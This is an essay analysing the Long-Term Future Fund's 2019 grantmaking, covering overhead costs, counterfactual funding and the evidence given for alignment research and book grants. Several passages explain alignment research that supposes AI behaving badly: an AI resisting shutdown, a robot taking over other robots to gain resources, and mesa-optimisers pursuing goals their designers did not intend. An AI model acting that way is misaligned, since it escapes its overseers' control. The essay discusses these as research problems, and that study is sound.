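Habryka rejected applications for several reasons besides not having time to check the applicant. He expected some plans to fail, often because people were attempting something very ambitious with few resources, or because their earlier work was not good enough. Some applicants had overlooked a possible harm, and explaining it to them would have taken too long. Others had apparently sent a barely relevant proposal to many funders. Some had asked for less than $10,000, the smallest grant the fund would make.

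The minimum existed because of the cost of processing a grant at CEA, which Habryka estimated at $2,000 to $3,000. He assumed that the work took 1.5 full-time employees, each of whom could have earned about $150,000 a year elsewhere, and he added 30 per cent tax on a CEA salary of $60,000. That gives ($150,000 + $18,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year. EA Funds made fewer than 100 grants a year, so the average cost was at least $2,520 per grant. He guessed that one additional grant would cost about half the average, between $1,000 and $2,000.

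| Grant | Average overhead of $2,000 to $3,000, as a share of the grant | Additional overhead of $1,000 to $2,000, as a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 to 300% | 100 to 200% |
| $10,000 | 20 to 30% | 10 to 20% |
| $30,000 | 7 to 10% | 3 to 7% |

These figures were Habryka's, not CEA's, and commenters questioned them. One thought he should not count all of a forgone salary as a loss to the movement, since most of it would have gone on living expenses. This commenter counted the full CEA salary but only a tenth of the forgone salary, as possible donations, and estimated the cost at $112,500 a year, or just over $1,100 per grant if there were 100 grants. Another calculated that Habryka's numbers implied 12 to 24 hours of work per additional grant, and couldn't see what would take so long.

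A minimum grant of $10,000 would be hard to justify even if Habryka's estimate was right. One commenter proposed that the fund should make a grant whenever its benefit was larger than the grant and CEA's costs together. A $5,000 grant could easily do $50,000 worth of good, so another $2,000 in costs would matter little. On this view, the overhead might justify a minimum of about $2,000. Managers could instead assume a fixed cost for every grant and count it against the application when scoring it.

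The heavy-tailed distribution that Habryka expected strengthens this objection. A $5,000 grant with $2,000 to $3,000 in overhead has to do 1.4 to 1.6 times as much good per dollar as one with no overhead. That difference is small if some projects are hundreds of times better than others. The same team had paid about $4,500 for the safety meeting at NeurIPS the previous November, and Habryka was happy with how it went.

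The minimum could also waste money. An applicant who needed $4,000 had a reason to ask for $10,000, and one commenter found it odd that the larger sum should be easier to get. But a commenter worried that weighing the overhead case by case would make managers spend more time on each small request and might lead them to favour applicants who were easy to assess. A standard charge of $2,000 would avoid most of the extra work, but it would not cover the managers' own time, which Habryka left out of his estimate and which does not shrink in proportion to the grant.

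### Who else might have paid

One commenter tried to estimate how much of the fund's support went to projects that other donors would have missed. The commenter counted every recommendation except CFAR, MIRI and Ought, which left 20 of the 23 recommendations and $673,150 of the $923,150, or 73 per cent of the money. The commenter presumed that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found or supported these projects without the fund.

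The commenter had not asked any of those donors, and several of the 20 recipients were already known to other funders:

- Lucius Caviola's $50,000 for psychology research at Harvard was the fund's share of a cost it split with the EA Meta Fund;
- Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform, had earlier grants from EA Grants and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and needed $27,000 because of complications with other funders;
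- EA Grants had considered paying for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that received $25,000, and agreed with Habryka that the fund should do it.

The 20 also include the two grants that private donors ended up funding: Lauren Lee's $20,000 for work on burnout and Mikhail Yagudin's $28,000 for giving books to mathematics olympiad contestants. EA Funds says Lee's donor knew of her application to the fund, so the managers may still have played a part in getting her the money.

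Without these five, the count falls to 15 of 23 recommendations and 57 per cent of the money. That is probably too strict, because a funder who knows of a project may still decide not to pay for it. The commenter also made a cautious count, of 16 recommendations and 58 per cent of the money, by leaving out four grants that other readers had criticised. But readers' approval of a grant has little to do with whether another donor would have made it. Neither count measures how good the projects were, since a poor project that every other funder had rejected would also qualify.

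The commenter was responding to Larks, who had doubted the year before that new managers would solve the fund's problem. Larks reasoned that the old manager must have come across plenty of small projects and would have funded them if his standards had really been lower than Open Philanthropy's. But Larks allowed that a larger team might find more uncontroversial projects. The April round fits that possibility better than the doubt, since only two of the fifteen recipients in the strict count were among the four whose grants had drawn repeated criticism.

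## The reasons published for funding alignment researchers

In 2019 the managers made thirteen grants for technical alignment research or for study leading to it, and they published a reason for each. Some of the reasons were based on work that anyone could read, and others mainly on a manager's conversations with the applicant.

### Counting the grants

This count covers grants that each went to a single named person who planned to do technical AI safety work or to study for it. It excludes grants to MIRI and Ought, and grants for camps, workshops and videos, even those about alignment.

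In April 2019, Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for research, and Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study. These five grants totalled $130,000, which was 14 per cent of what the managers recommended and 15 per cent of the amount EA Funds lists as paid. In August, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ($30,000) and Alexander Siegenfeld ($20,000) received grants for research, and Stag Lynn ($23,000) and Joar Skalse ($10,000) received grants for study. The November grants went to Vojtěch Kovařík ($43,000), John Wentworth ($30,000), Daniel Demski ($30,000) and Joe Collman ($10,000). Kovařík and Collman were partly learning the field, but they count as researchers because both planned to do research at the same time.

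Sören Mindermann's grant is harder to classify. The fund gave him $36,982 to supplement his stipend as he started a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford. But he had arranged a second supervisor so that he could concentrate on AI strategy, the study of how AI might develop and how governments and companies should respond. His grant therefore belongs with Tegan McCaslin's two, which were for forecasting and strategy.

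Adding McCaslin's $70,000 raises the year's share from 19 to 23 per cent, and adding every individual grant for AI strategy or policy research raises it to 33 per cent. August's share changes most, largely because Jess Whittlestone received $75,080 for AI policy research at Cambridge.

| Round | Technical research | With study grants | With AI strategy and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
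| April 2019, paid | $120,000 (14%) | $130,000 (15%) | $200,000 (23%) |
| August 2019 | $50,000 (12%) | $83,000 (20%) | $225,062 (54%) |
| November 2019 | $113,000 (24%) | $113,000 (24%) | $153,000 (33%) |
| All of 2019 | $283,000 (16%) | $326,000 (19%) | $578,062 (33%) |

### Why the managers wanted conceptual research

Most of the research was conceptual. Alex Zhu described four of the people he recommended as doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to replace a muddled idea with one clear enough to reason about. Habryka wrote on the August page of EA Funds that this was his best guess for the most important kind of alignment research, and that it was the kind he most wanted to fund.

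He explained what progress in it looks like by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, on the problem of the off switch. People begin by joking that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then they notice that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to being switched off, so that it neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method that failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress, because anyone who has understood it knows better than to ignore the problem. He expected the methods that eventually work to have very simple cores, which other people will think they could have come up with themselves.

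If he was right, grantmakers have a difficult job, because a good idea may look obvious once someone has written it down, and impressive mathematics may contribute very little. Habryka warned against aiming for a lot of formalism, since researchers can end up fitting the idea to the format. He thought some work had the right amount, including *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by MIRI researchers about agents that are part of the world they reason about.

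He also had some evidence that conceptual work could succeed. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April announcement, he cited a MIRI algorithm that learns reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. He wasn't sure how useful the result would be, but it surprised him because he had long been pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could make progress at all.

### Alex Turner and the side effects of AI

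Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching. He asked for money to spend one or more terms on alignment instead. The summer before, he had worked on impact measurement, the study of how to stop an AI system from changing the world far more than its task requires. The standard example is an AI that makes paperclips, and Turner wanted an equation that would make it stop after a few thousand.

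A designer could list everything the system should leave alone, but the list would never be complete. Turner's method, Attainable Utility Preservation, uses a different test. It measures how much an action changes the system's own ability to achieve a set of other goals, and subtracts a penalty for the change. Without the scaling factor that keeps the penalty comparable across tasks, the formula is:

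adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could do at another goal, numbered i, if it started pursuing that goal after taking action a. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The vertical bars turn losses into positive numbers, so the penalty applies whether the action makes the other goals harder or easier to achieve. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

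In an invented example, a cleaning robot has λ set to 0.5 and two other goals, keeping a vase whole and tidying a bookshelf. If it does nothing, it could score 8 on the vase and 5 on the bookshelf.

| Action | Ordinary reward | Possible scores afterwards | Total change | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fast and break the vase | 10 | 0 and 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Clean carefully | 9 | 8 and 4 | 1 | 8.5 |
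| Take over the building's other robots | 15 | 10 and 20 | 17 | 6.5 |

The penalty makes the robot clean carefully instead of taking over the other robots. The takeover matters most for advanced AI, because controlling more resources makes many different goals easier to achieve. The penalty can therefore discourage a system from seizing control even if nobody thought to forbid it. But the result depends on the choice of other goals and on λ. When λ is 0.1, the robot still takes over, with an adjusted reward of 13.3, and when λ is above 9, it does nothing.

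Habryka recommended the grant mainly because of how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong and asked readers what to study next. He started on open problems long before finishing the background reading that people usually recommend. He also wrote up his ideas clearly, sought criticism early and quickly made new contributions to his subfield, and he had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many other people to follow this path.

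He thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He also worried that the grant could draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious. But other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work. Without their enthusiasm, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not as much as $30,000. He said he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view in this case.

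Deferring to people who know a subject better is reasonable, but here those people disagreed, and Habryka had to decide which of them to follow. He didn't name the people on either side or give their arguments. Readers could check his claims about Turner's working habits against the posts and textbook reviews, but they couldn't check the opinions that had decided the matter. He also didn't explain why impact measures would fail, so Turner's supporters had nothing specific to answer.

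Habryka said the grant endorsed Turner's process rather than his research direction, and that he hoped the fund would support others who worked the same way. The grant is easier to justify by Turner himself than by his method, because a doctoral student who learns fast and publishes his mistakes can move to a better problem later.

Habryka similarly deferred to others' judgment on Mindermann. Mindermann's second supervisor, Allan Dafoe, led an AI governance research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Habryka wasn't very excited about the group's work, but he trusted Nick Bostrom and several other FHI researchers a lot. He also had a good impression of Mindermann from working with him at CEA.

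### Three researchers recommended by Zhu in April

Three quarters of the money for technical research in April went to Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo, all on Zhu's recommendation.

Kunapuli wanted to understand two familiar AI safety problems by studying them in biology. One is safe exploration, which means letting a system try new actions without causing a disaster. The other is distributional shift, which happens when a system operates under conditions unlike those in its training.

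Something like both problems arises in evolution. A mutation may do nothing, harm the organism or help it. A helpful mutation also changes the conditions for every other species nearby, and the ecosystem then either settles into a new balance or collapses. Kunapuli was surprised that most mutations neither kill their carriers nor bring down ecosystems, given that a genome has tens of thousands of interacting genes and an ecosystem has billions of organisms. He hoped to learn how nature produces systems that keep changing yet survive.

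It is a good question, but the comparison with AI has a weakness. Evolution can continue after a fatal experiment because each one usually kills a single organism, whereas an engineer worried about advanced AI may not be able to risk even one. Today's ecosystems are also the ones that didn't collapse. In the explanation, Zhu did not discuss either difficulty or describe what Kunapuli would produce.

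Srinivasan wanted to prove what an AI system can and cannot think about, using facts about its architecture and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo can represent patterns on a Go board and sequences of future moves, which aren't expressive enough to contain a plan for taking over the world. Researchers already rely on intuitions like this when they decide that a system is safe.

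Zhu gave several reasons to want proof rather than rely on intuition. Powerful optimisation can find solutions no human expected, so the intuitions may be wrong. Competing companies have a motive to persuade themselves that their systems are safe. And if AI improves very quickly, a single dangerous system could cause human extinction, which leaves no room for a mistaken guess.

This case was the clearest of the three because a reader can see what a successful result would look like. Such a result would be most useful for systems with narrow abilities. A system trained on much of human writing can represent plans of almost every kind, so a proof that it cannot represent a dangerous one may not exist. Without such a proof, researchers would need to know which plans the system is likely to act on.

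Girardo's proposal, "A research agenda rigorously connecting the internal and external views of value synthesis", is the hardest to assess. Zhu explained that Girardo was using type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience to look for the basic elements from which a mind could build layers of abstraction. A simple example is how people recognise edges, then shapes, then a chair. Zhu didn't explain how the research would make AI safer or what Girardo had found so far. The proposal was a natural candidate for Habryka's concern about formalism, but the announcement included no example of Girardo's work for a reader to judge.

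Zhu justified the three grants in almost the same words. He thought each man's research directions were promising, or "very promising" in Girardo's case, and said he learned a lot about AI safety every time they talked. He added that Kunapuli had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months helping to run an AI hardware startup, and that Srinivasan had led a six-person engineering team at a software company he and Zhu had founded, and had worked on image classification before dropping out of MIT. For Girardo, Zhu cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI.

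Learning a lot from someone is some evidence that they think well about a subject, but weaker evidence that they can finish research on their own. Zhu also gave no example of what he had learned. Because he said the same about all three, donors couldn't tell which grant he thought was best or what would have persuaded him to reject one.

Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of all three men's work. This could have made up for much of what was missing, because they knew the field and could have advised the managers on whether to renew the grants. But Zhu didn't say who would do the assessment, when, or by what standard, and he didn't promise to publish the results. Nobody reported an assessment in the long discussion under the April announcement, and the August page doesn't mention one, though the grants were then less than six months old. An assessment made after the money is paid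 can improve later grants, but it gives donors no reason to trust the first one.

### Two more in August

Zhu gave somewhat better evidence for the two researchers he recommended in August. Gietelink Oldenziel was studying self-reference, which matters for AI because a system that reasons about the world must also reason about itself. He planned to use category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the relations between them, and the related fields of type theory and topos theory. Zhu thought this could lead to significant progress on MIRI's research agenda. He had talked to Gietelink Oldenziel in some depth and praised his research taste and clarity of thought.

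MIRI had also offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, which is better evidence than a compliment because MIRI's researchers would have to spend time on him. Zhu expected the $30,000 to last about a year and a half after the internship, or about $20,000 a year. Zhu also said that Gietelink Oldenziel would report regularly to MIRI's researchers and get their feedback, a more definite arrangement than the one in April.

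Siegenfeld, a fifth-year doctoral student in physics at MIT, wanted better mathematics for describing one system at several scales. A physicist can describe a gas by the motion of each molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions are correct. An AI with a useful model of the world would need to move between such levels. Siegenfeld planned to build on the work of his adviser, Yaneer Bar-Yam, the president of the institute where Kunapuli had spent a summer.

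Siegenfeld's technical ability had impressed both Zhu and Benson-Tilsen, who recommended the grant. MIRI's researchers were to evaluate the results of this grant too, but he also planned to publish a paper that donors could read.

### John Wentworth, Daniel Demski and public work

In the autumn of 2019, a reader of the EA Forum asked why so few of the fund's independent AI safety researchers had much of an online presence. The only exceptions the reader knew of from the April and August rounds were Turner and David Manheim, who worked on strategy. The reader was most excited about funding people who wrote interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, and named five, including Wentworth. Habryka replied that he was also most excited about people who took part in these discussions, but that relatively few of them applied. Some of the existing grantees had come to the fund through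 Zhu's networking.

Wentworth got his grant in the next round. He proposed to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agents, which are agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is much smaller than its world, so it can't keep track of every atom and has to work with summaries. Wentworth wanted to know what makes a summary good.

He developed the idea that a good summary of a system keeps all the information relevant to things far away from it and discards the rest. If X is the full state of the system, f(X) is the summary and Y is anything far away, the summary is good when P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X). This means that someone who knows only the summary can predict the distant things as well as someone who knows every detail.

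Ten identical lamps in a house can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, but the power station is affected only by how many are on. Its engineers can therefore track 11 possible values, 0 to 10, instead of 1,024 without losing any information they need.

The theory bears on alignment because people care about things like trees and friends, which are summaries of enormous numbers of atoms. An AI would have to use similar summaries to understand what people want. Wentworth planned to test his theory on real systems so that he would find out quickly when it was wrong, an advantage over purely philosophical work. People already know which summaries of an electrical circuit are useful, for instance, so he could check the theory's results against them.

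The Long-Term Future Fund's November announcement explained the grant to Wentworth in a short paragraph. Habryka wrote that Wentworth had proposed research directions at MIRI's summer programme that excited MIRI's researchers, and that several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had engaged with them in detail and commented favourably. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for the grant.

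A donor could check this by reading the posts, the experts' comments under them and Wentworth's responses to objections. The comments showed who approved of the work and why, information donors didn't have about the researchers who had vouched for Turner. Most donors still couldn't judge the mathematics themselves, and favourable comments don't prove that a theory is right.

Demski's write-up contained the most detailed research plan of any alignment grant that year. He had attended MIRI's summer programmes in 2017 and 2018, and people he had worked with there recommended him. He was finishing a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, and his application linked to a very rough draft.

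The paper was about why a rational agent should have probabilities and utilities. Demski assumed that an agent would have preferences among its actions if it knew exactly which world it was in. If those preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can be written as numbers, or utilities, for each world. The agent doesn't know which world is real, so it needs a way to combine these numbers. Demski first ruled out any option if another is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, the complete class theorem then implies that each remaining option is the best choice for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

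Someone leaving home, for instance, can take an umbrella, a heavy coat or neither. The umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 6 in dry weather, the coat is worth 5 in either, and taking neither is worth 2 in rain and 10 in dry weather. The umbrella is better than the coat in both kinds of weather, so nobody should choose the coat. If p is the probability of rain, the umbrella is better than taking neither when 8p + 6(1 − p) is greater than 2p + 10(1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.4. A person who takes the umbrella therefore acts as if the chance of rain is 40 per cent or more, even if they have never thought about probability.

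The 40 per cent figure depends on how the utilities in the two kinds of weather compare. Doubling the utilities for rain lowers it to 25 per cent, so a choice reveals probabilities and utilities only in combination. Demski thought that the theorem established so much of the result that he could drop one or more of the original axioms and still reach it. A mathematician could check whether that was true, but the write-up didn't discuss whether it would help anyone build a safe AI.

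### Paying people to learn

Five grants went to people who were entering the field or studying for it. Their write-ups needed to show that the person was likely to become useful, but only some had much evidence to draw on.

Lummis planned to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. This included reading textbooks, writing standard deep learning algorithms from scratch, joining a safety reading group in Montreal and building a public index of safety papers. Habryka thought time to study was especially valuable for people on an academic path, because they might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable, which he generally thought was harmful. He also wanted Montreal to have an organiser who understood the technical work.

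He was less confident in this grant than in any other he recommended that round. He didn't know Lummis well, hadn't looked closely at the positive reviews he had received and had seen no clear evidence of Lummis's judgement. He accepted less checking because the $10,000 grant was the smallest of the round and unlikely to do much harm. His main reason for supporting it was that Lummis had already run a successful event with a grant from the fund.

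Lynn's plans were vaguer. He wanted to spend a year improving his programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory. He might also become an unpaid assistant to someone busy in the movement, or work on certificates of impact, a scheme to record who deserves credit for a project and help funders with different values coordinate. Zhu admitted he didn't yet know what Lynn would do, but thought Lynn would do more good this way than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job.

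The evidence was mostly about Lynn's talent. Lynn had won a gold medal in Latvia's 2015 mathematics olympiad and had helped two summer programmes for gifted school students choose participants and improve their teaching. Habryka added his own comments because Lynn was living with Zhu at the time. He considered olympiad results one of the best predictors of who will make progress on AI safety, but gave no figures to support this. A medal is easy to verify, but it can't show that someone should leave university without a definite project.

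Skalse was about to start the last year of a degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford. He asked for computing power to train large models, and money to stay in Oxford during vacations and attend conferences. He had already co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers. Training an AI is a search for a system that scores well, and it may find a mesa-optimiser, which is a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the one the designers intended. For example, if every maze in training has a green exit, a system may learn to look for green things and later ignore a red exit.

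Habryka thought this was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment of the previous twelve months, after *Embedded Agency*. It helped him see where the optimisation happens in AlphaGo Zero and think about whether a program like it would become dangerous if scaled up. Srinivasan wanted to settle a similar question by proof. Habryka estimated that he would have needed many months to put these ideas together himself. He didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but he believed that all the authors had done significant work, apart from one who supervised.

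Like Zhu in April, Habryka recommended someone whose ideas had taught him a lot. But he named the paper and described what he had learned from it, so readers could judge whether he was right. His write-up, for one of the smallest grants, contained the fullest assessment of a piece of alignment research in any of the year's write-ups about individuals.

Kovařík had done research in mathematics and game theory and had just finished an internship at FHI. He wanted a year to visit research organisations and try out several directions in AI safety. The managers spoke to an FHI researcher, who said he had done well there. They mentioned no other evidence in the write-up and didn't describe any of the directions he might take. An internship is a good test of a researcher, since colleagues can see how someone works over weeks or months, but the managers didn't publish the reasons for the FHI researcher's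 assessment.

Collman wanted to learn about AI safety while studying debate, a proposed way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, the judge can recognise a right answer they couldn't have found alone. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, would guide Collman's work. Habryka recommended the $10,000 grant mostly because of referrals and testimonials. He thought Krueger was doing good work, and trusted him largely because he had collaborated with other people Habryka trusted, at FHI, DeepMind and elsewhere. The write-up gave no information about Collman's abilities.

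### What an outsider could check

The write-ups for Turner, Wentworth, Demski and Skalse all referred to alignment work that readers could look up. These four received $100,000, or 31 per cent of the $326,000 granted to all thirteen. For the other nine, a donor could verify some facts, such as Lynn's medal or Siegenfeld's place at MIT, but had to rely on the managers and their referees for most of the case for funding them. Zhu named Benson-Tilsen, so a donor could at least find out what he worked on, but the FHI researcher who vouched for Kovařík was anonymous.

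The managers may have had more evidence than they published. Their November write-ups were short because they were busy with fundraising and internal changes, and Habryka planned to publish more detailed reasons within a few weeks. Conceptual researchers at the start of their careers may also have little work to show. But donors could judge a grant only from what the managers published, and the managers did not publish better evidence for the larger grants. They cited one anonymous opinion for Kovařík's $43,000 grant, the largest of the thirteen, but for Skalse's $10,000 grant they cited a paper and explained in detail why it mattered.

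## The case for demanding evidence that outsiders can check

Readers of the April 2019 announcement argued most about a $28,000 grant for copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction, and much more about the community and education grants in general than about the research grants. A commenter called Morgan wrote the most detailed criticism, objecting to both the books and the standard of evidence behind the grant.

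### Morgan's argument

Effective altruists tell donors to use evidence and careful analysis to find the best causes, rather than give to whatever feels right. Morgan quoted this advice and argued that the managers should follow it too. The EA Funds homepage promised to maximise the effectiveness of donations, so the managers had to show that a grant was among the best uses of the money, not just that it did some good.

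Morgan didn't expect a trial of every project. If there was no evidence that outsiders could examine, Morgan would accept strong published reasoning, but an uncertain grant needed a lot of it.

It is reasonable to ask a pooled fund for evidence that outsiders can check. Its donors let the managers choose the grants, most donors don't know the managers, and the results may take decades to appear. Published reasons are almost the only way donors can tell good judgement from confidence. Morgan thought that if effective altruism was no more rigorous than other charities, newcomers had no reason to join.

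The movement's online introduction recommended EA Funds to those same newcomers. Morgan at first argued that the funds could not be both a place for risky donations and the standard recommendation, then explained that the main problem was the lack of a clear warning. Habryka pointed to the warning on the fund's page about early, unproven opportunities, but donors who followed the introduction's advice might never have read it.

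Habryka thought his reasoning about the books was strong enough for someone who knew about community-building and work on the long-term future, though not necessarily for "a completely independent observer". Morgan was complaining about a similar limitation.

Habryka gave a better defence when he explained the grant to CFAR. He wrote that the early arguments for taking AI risk seriously had seemed weird, and that experiments could hardly test them. They caught on only because some people were willing to follow long chains of reasoning. If donors had insisted on experimental evidence, the fund's main cause might never have received any money. But Morgan's standard allowed for reasoning, and anyone could read and criticise the arguments about AI risk. Their success is a good reason to accept public arguments without experiments, but a much weaker reason to accept a manager's private impressions.

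### A novel for 650 young mathematicians

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a fan fiction of about 2,000 pages by Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, and is free to read online. Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give printed sets to contestants at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv in 2019 and the International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg in 2020, where the organisers would hand them out as prizes.

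About 650 people would receive books. At $43 for a set of four hardbacks, the books would cost $27,950, which explains the $28,000. Yagudin said $43 was an upper limit. He expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for the first contest and less for the second, because of the larger print run. At $34 to $40 for everyone, the total would be $22,100 to $26,000.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, Habryka divided the case for the grant into three questions: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

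He thought the book taught scientific thinking in several ways. Its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses that fail. Real findings from genetics and psychology shape the plot, and an attentive reader can solve the story's puzzles before the end. Some characters also care deeply about humanity's long-term future and act on that concern. As evidence that this worked, he said a substantial number of the community's top people, including some of the round's grantees and some of the fund's managers, had joined because of the book or credited it with their approach.

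This shows that the book has had a large effect on some people, but not how often this happens. Habryka wrote that hundreds of thousands had read it, and the managers were much more likely to meet the readers it had changed than the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300,000 people have read it and 300 of them now do valuable work as a result, or one in 1,000. If a fifth of the 650 contestants read their copies, and those who do are ten times as likely as other readers to end up doing such work, the grant produces 1.3 such people at about $21,500 each. That would be good value for a fund that pays $30,000 for a year of one person's research. If they are only as likely as other readers to do so, the cost is about $215,000 each. Habryka published no such estimate, so readers couldn't see which assumptions he relied on.

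He had better reasons for choosing olympiad contestants. They were very able, and young enough not to have settled on a university or a career. He preferred mathematics to other contests because it seemed more useful for problems like AI alignment, and because SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for talented school students, could take in anyone the novel had inspired. A commenter cited *Invisible Geniuses*, a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule. It found that gold medallists at the international olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as PhD graduates of the ten best American mathematics departments. Most contestants don't win gold, but this is good evidence that the contest identifies exceptional mathematicians, though not that the novel would change what they do.

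Habryka called the team the weakest part of the case. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. But Yagudin was working with SPARC, which had given away similar books, and with the people who had printed the novel in Russian. The organisers also had experience looking after minors. Habryka felt comfortable recommending the grant partly because he thought it could do little harm.

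### Cheaper books and other objections

Morgan asked why anyone who wanted contestants to join the movement would give them a novel that hardly mentioned it. *The Life You Can Save*, *Doing Good Better* and *80,000 Hours* were more relevant and cheaper, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Terzic, another commenter, also thought the fund could give contestants material more directly about effective altruism or AI for less money. Buying 650 copies of a $10 paperback would cost $6,500, and a set of the novel would need to do more than four times as much good as the paperback to be worth its price.

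Yagudin replied that the other books would probably not have been possible as prizes. The organisers he contacted had read the novel, and he thought this had done a lot to make the gift possible. If he was right, the alternative at these two contests was no book. His reply does not settle Morgan's larger question of whether $28,000 could do more good elsewhere.

A commenter called Jan thought nobody should try to recruit the contestants to effective altruism. He would rather they learned to think independently, even if they then decided that the movement had major flaws. Habryka agreed, and said it would be wrong to try to persuade school students to join. Yagudin seems to have had a somewhat different aim. He told Morgan that he too worried that the novel wasn't close enough to effective altruism, and hoped a leaflet and the summer programmes would make up for it. His application had offered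 a leaflet on effective altruism and rationality, but Habryka expected one about the summer programmes and thought the gift should not mention the movement. A grant meant to bring people into effective altruism would need different measures of success from one meant to improve their thinking.

Morgan also doubted that olympiad winners needed a book to teach them reasoning. Ben Pace answered that solving hard problems is only one level of the skill. He had known many students at Oxford who could calculate very well but couldn't apply the mathematics or explain exactly what they had done. He considered the books one of the safest bets in the round. Habryka had taken part in SPARC events that tried to teach such skills to olympiad winners, and was confident that the winners lacked them. Both men had relevant experience, but neither offered evidence that people reason better after reading the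 novel.

Another of Morgan's complaints turned out to be a misunderstanding. The application mentioned oral agreements with the organisers, and Morgan was alarmed that anyone had promised books without the money to buy them. Yagudin explained that he had only asked whether the organisers would want the books if he found a sponsor.

The commenters also discussed whether to give out the whole novel. One worried that four thick volumes would put people off, and suggested splitting the novel into six and sending the first two or three. Habryka thought a good first impression on a top contestant was easily worth more than $50, and that the full set cost only about $30 more than a booklet of the opening chapters. He had lent his printed copy to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had sent a link or lent only the first few chapters. He wasn't very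 confident and thought it was a close decision.

This was a chance to collect the sort of evidence Morgan wanted. Yagudin could have given half the contestants the full set and the other half only the first volume, then asked them a year later what they had read and whether it had made any difference. He said there was no time to experiment before the first contest but plenty before the second.

Terzic also objected that the grant could damage the reputation of a fund that was supposed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and that it suited the EA Meta Fund better. Another commenter, whose concerns were minor, said that people who think the novel is badly written, or who dislike fan fiction, might come to think less of effective altruism. Habryka expected little such harm because the books would carry no obvious link to the movement. He also said that many olympiad participants already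 knew the novel. But that makes the grant less useful as well as less risky, since a copy does little for someone who has already read it.

Another commenter was worried about the announcement rather than the books, and thought the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Secrecy might have protected the movement's reputation, but it would have prevented donors from examining the fund's reasons for the grant.

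### CFAR and two researchers

Lauren Lee had been an instructor at CFAR for about two years. She asked for $20,000 to spend a year thinking about rationality and trying out projects such as workshops and one-to-one sessions for people working on existential risk. Habryka didn't know her work well enough to judge it, but people he trusted had praised it. He also thought he was unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project.

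A commenter thought two years in the field should have produced more concrete evidence. The planned sessions and workshops also resembled what CFAR already did, and it wasn't clear why a former employee would do them better. The commenter added that organisations had a history of giving money to members of the Bay Area community on easy terms, almost as sinecures.

The grant is easier to defend as support for someone leaving a badly paid job than as payment for a project. Habryka gave this reason too, much as he had for McCaslin. On that reasoning, though, the fund was making up for CFAR's low salaries, which its donors had not clearly agreed to do. Another commenter suggested that someone could want such support to exist and still think it should come from elsewhere.

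The $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman raised a similar problem. Habryka admitted he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence that an outsider could verify. When a commenter asked what Flexman had done before, Habryka mentioned research at Brown University, a profitable small hedge fund and good scores in forecasting tournaments. If the write-up had included these details, readers could at least have asked about them. In this case, asking for evidence produced some with almost no effort.

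The $150,000 for CFAR was the largest recommendation of the round, and Habryka himself made most of the case against it. All the founding staff and many other early employees had left. The remaining staff didn't seem excited about the introductory workshops, which he considered one of the best things CFAR did. CFAR was also struggling to attract talented people, and he feared it now put personal productivity ahead of finding the truth.

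He recommended the money anyway, because he thought the workshops had taught the community better habits of argument, made some people much more effective and brought others into work on existential risk. CFAR was also unusually short of money, having skipped its autumn fundraiser while it investigated its mistakes over a panel for handling disputes in the community. Without a grant, it might have to lay off much of its staff, which would be hard to undo. The $150,000 would keep it going until the next round, and he planned to learn more about its future by then.

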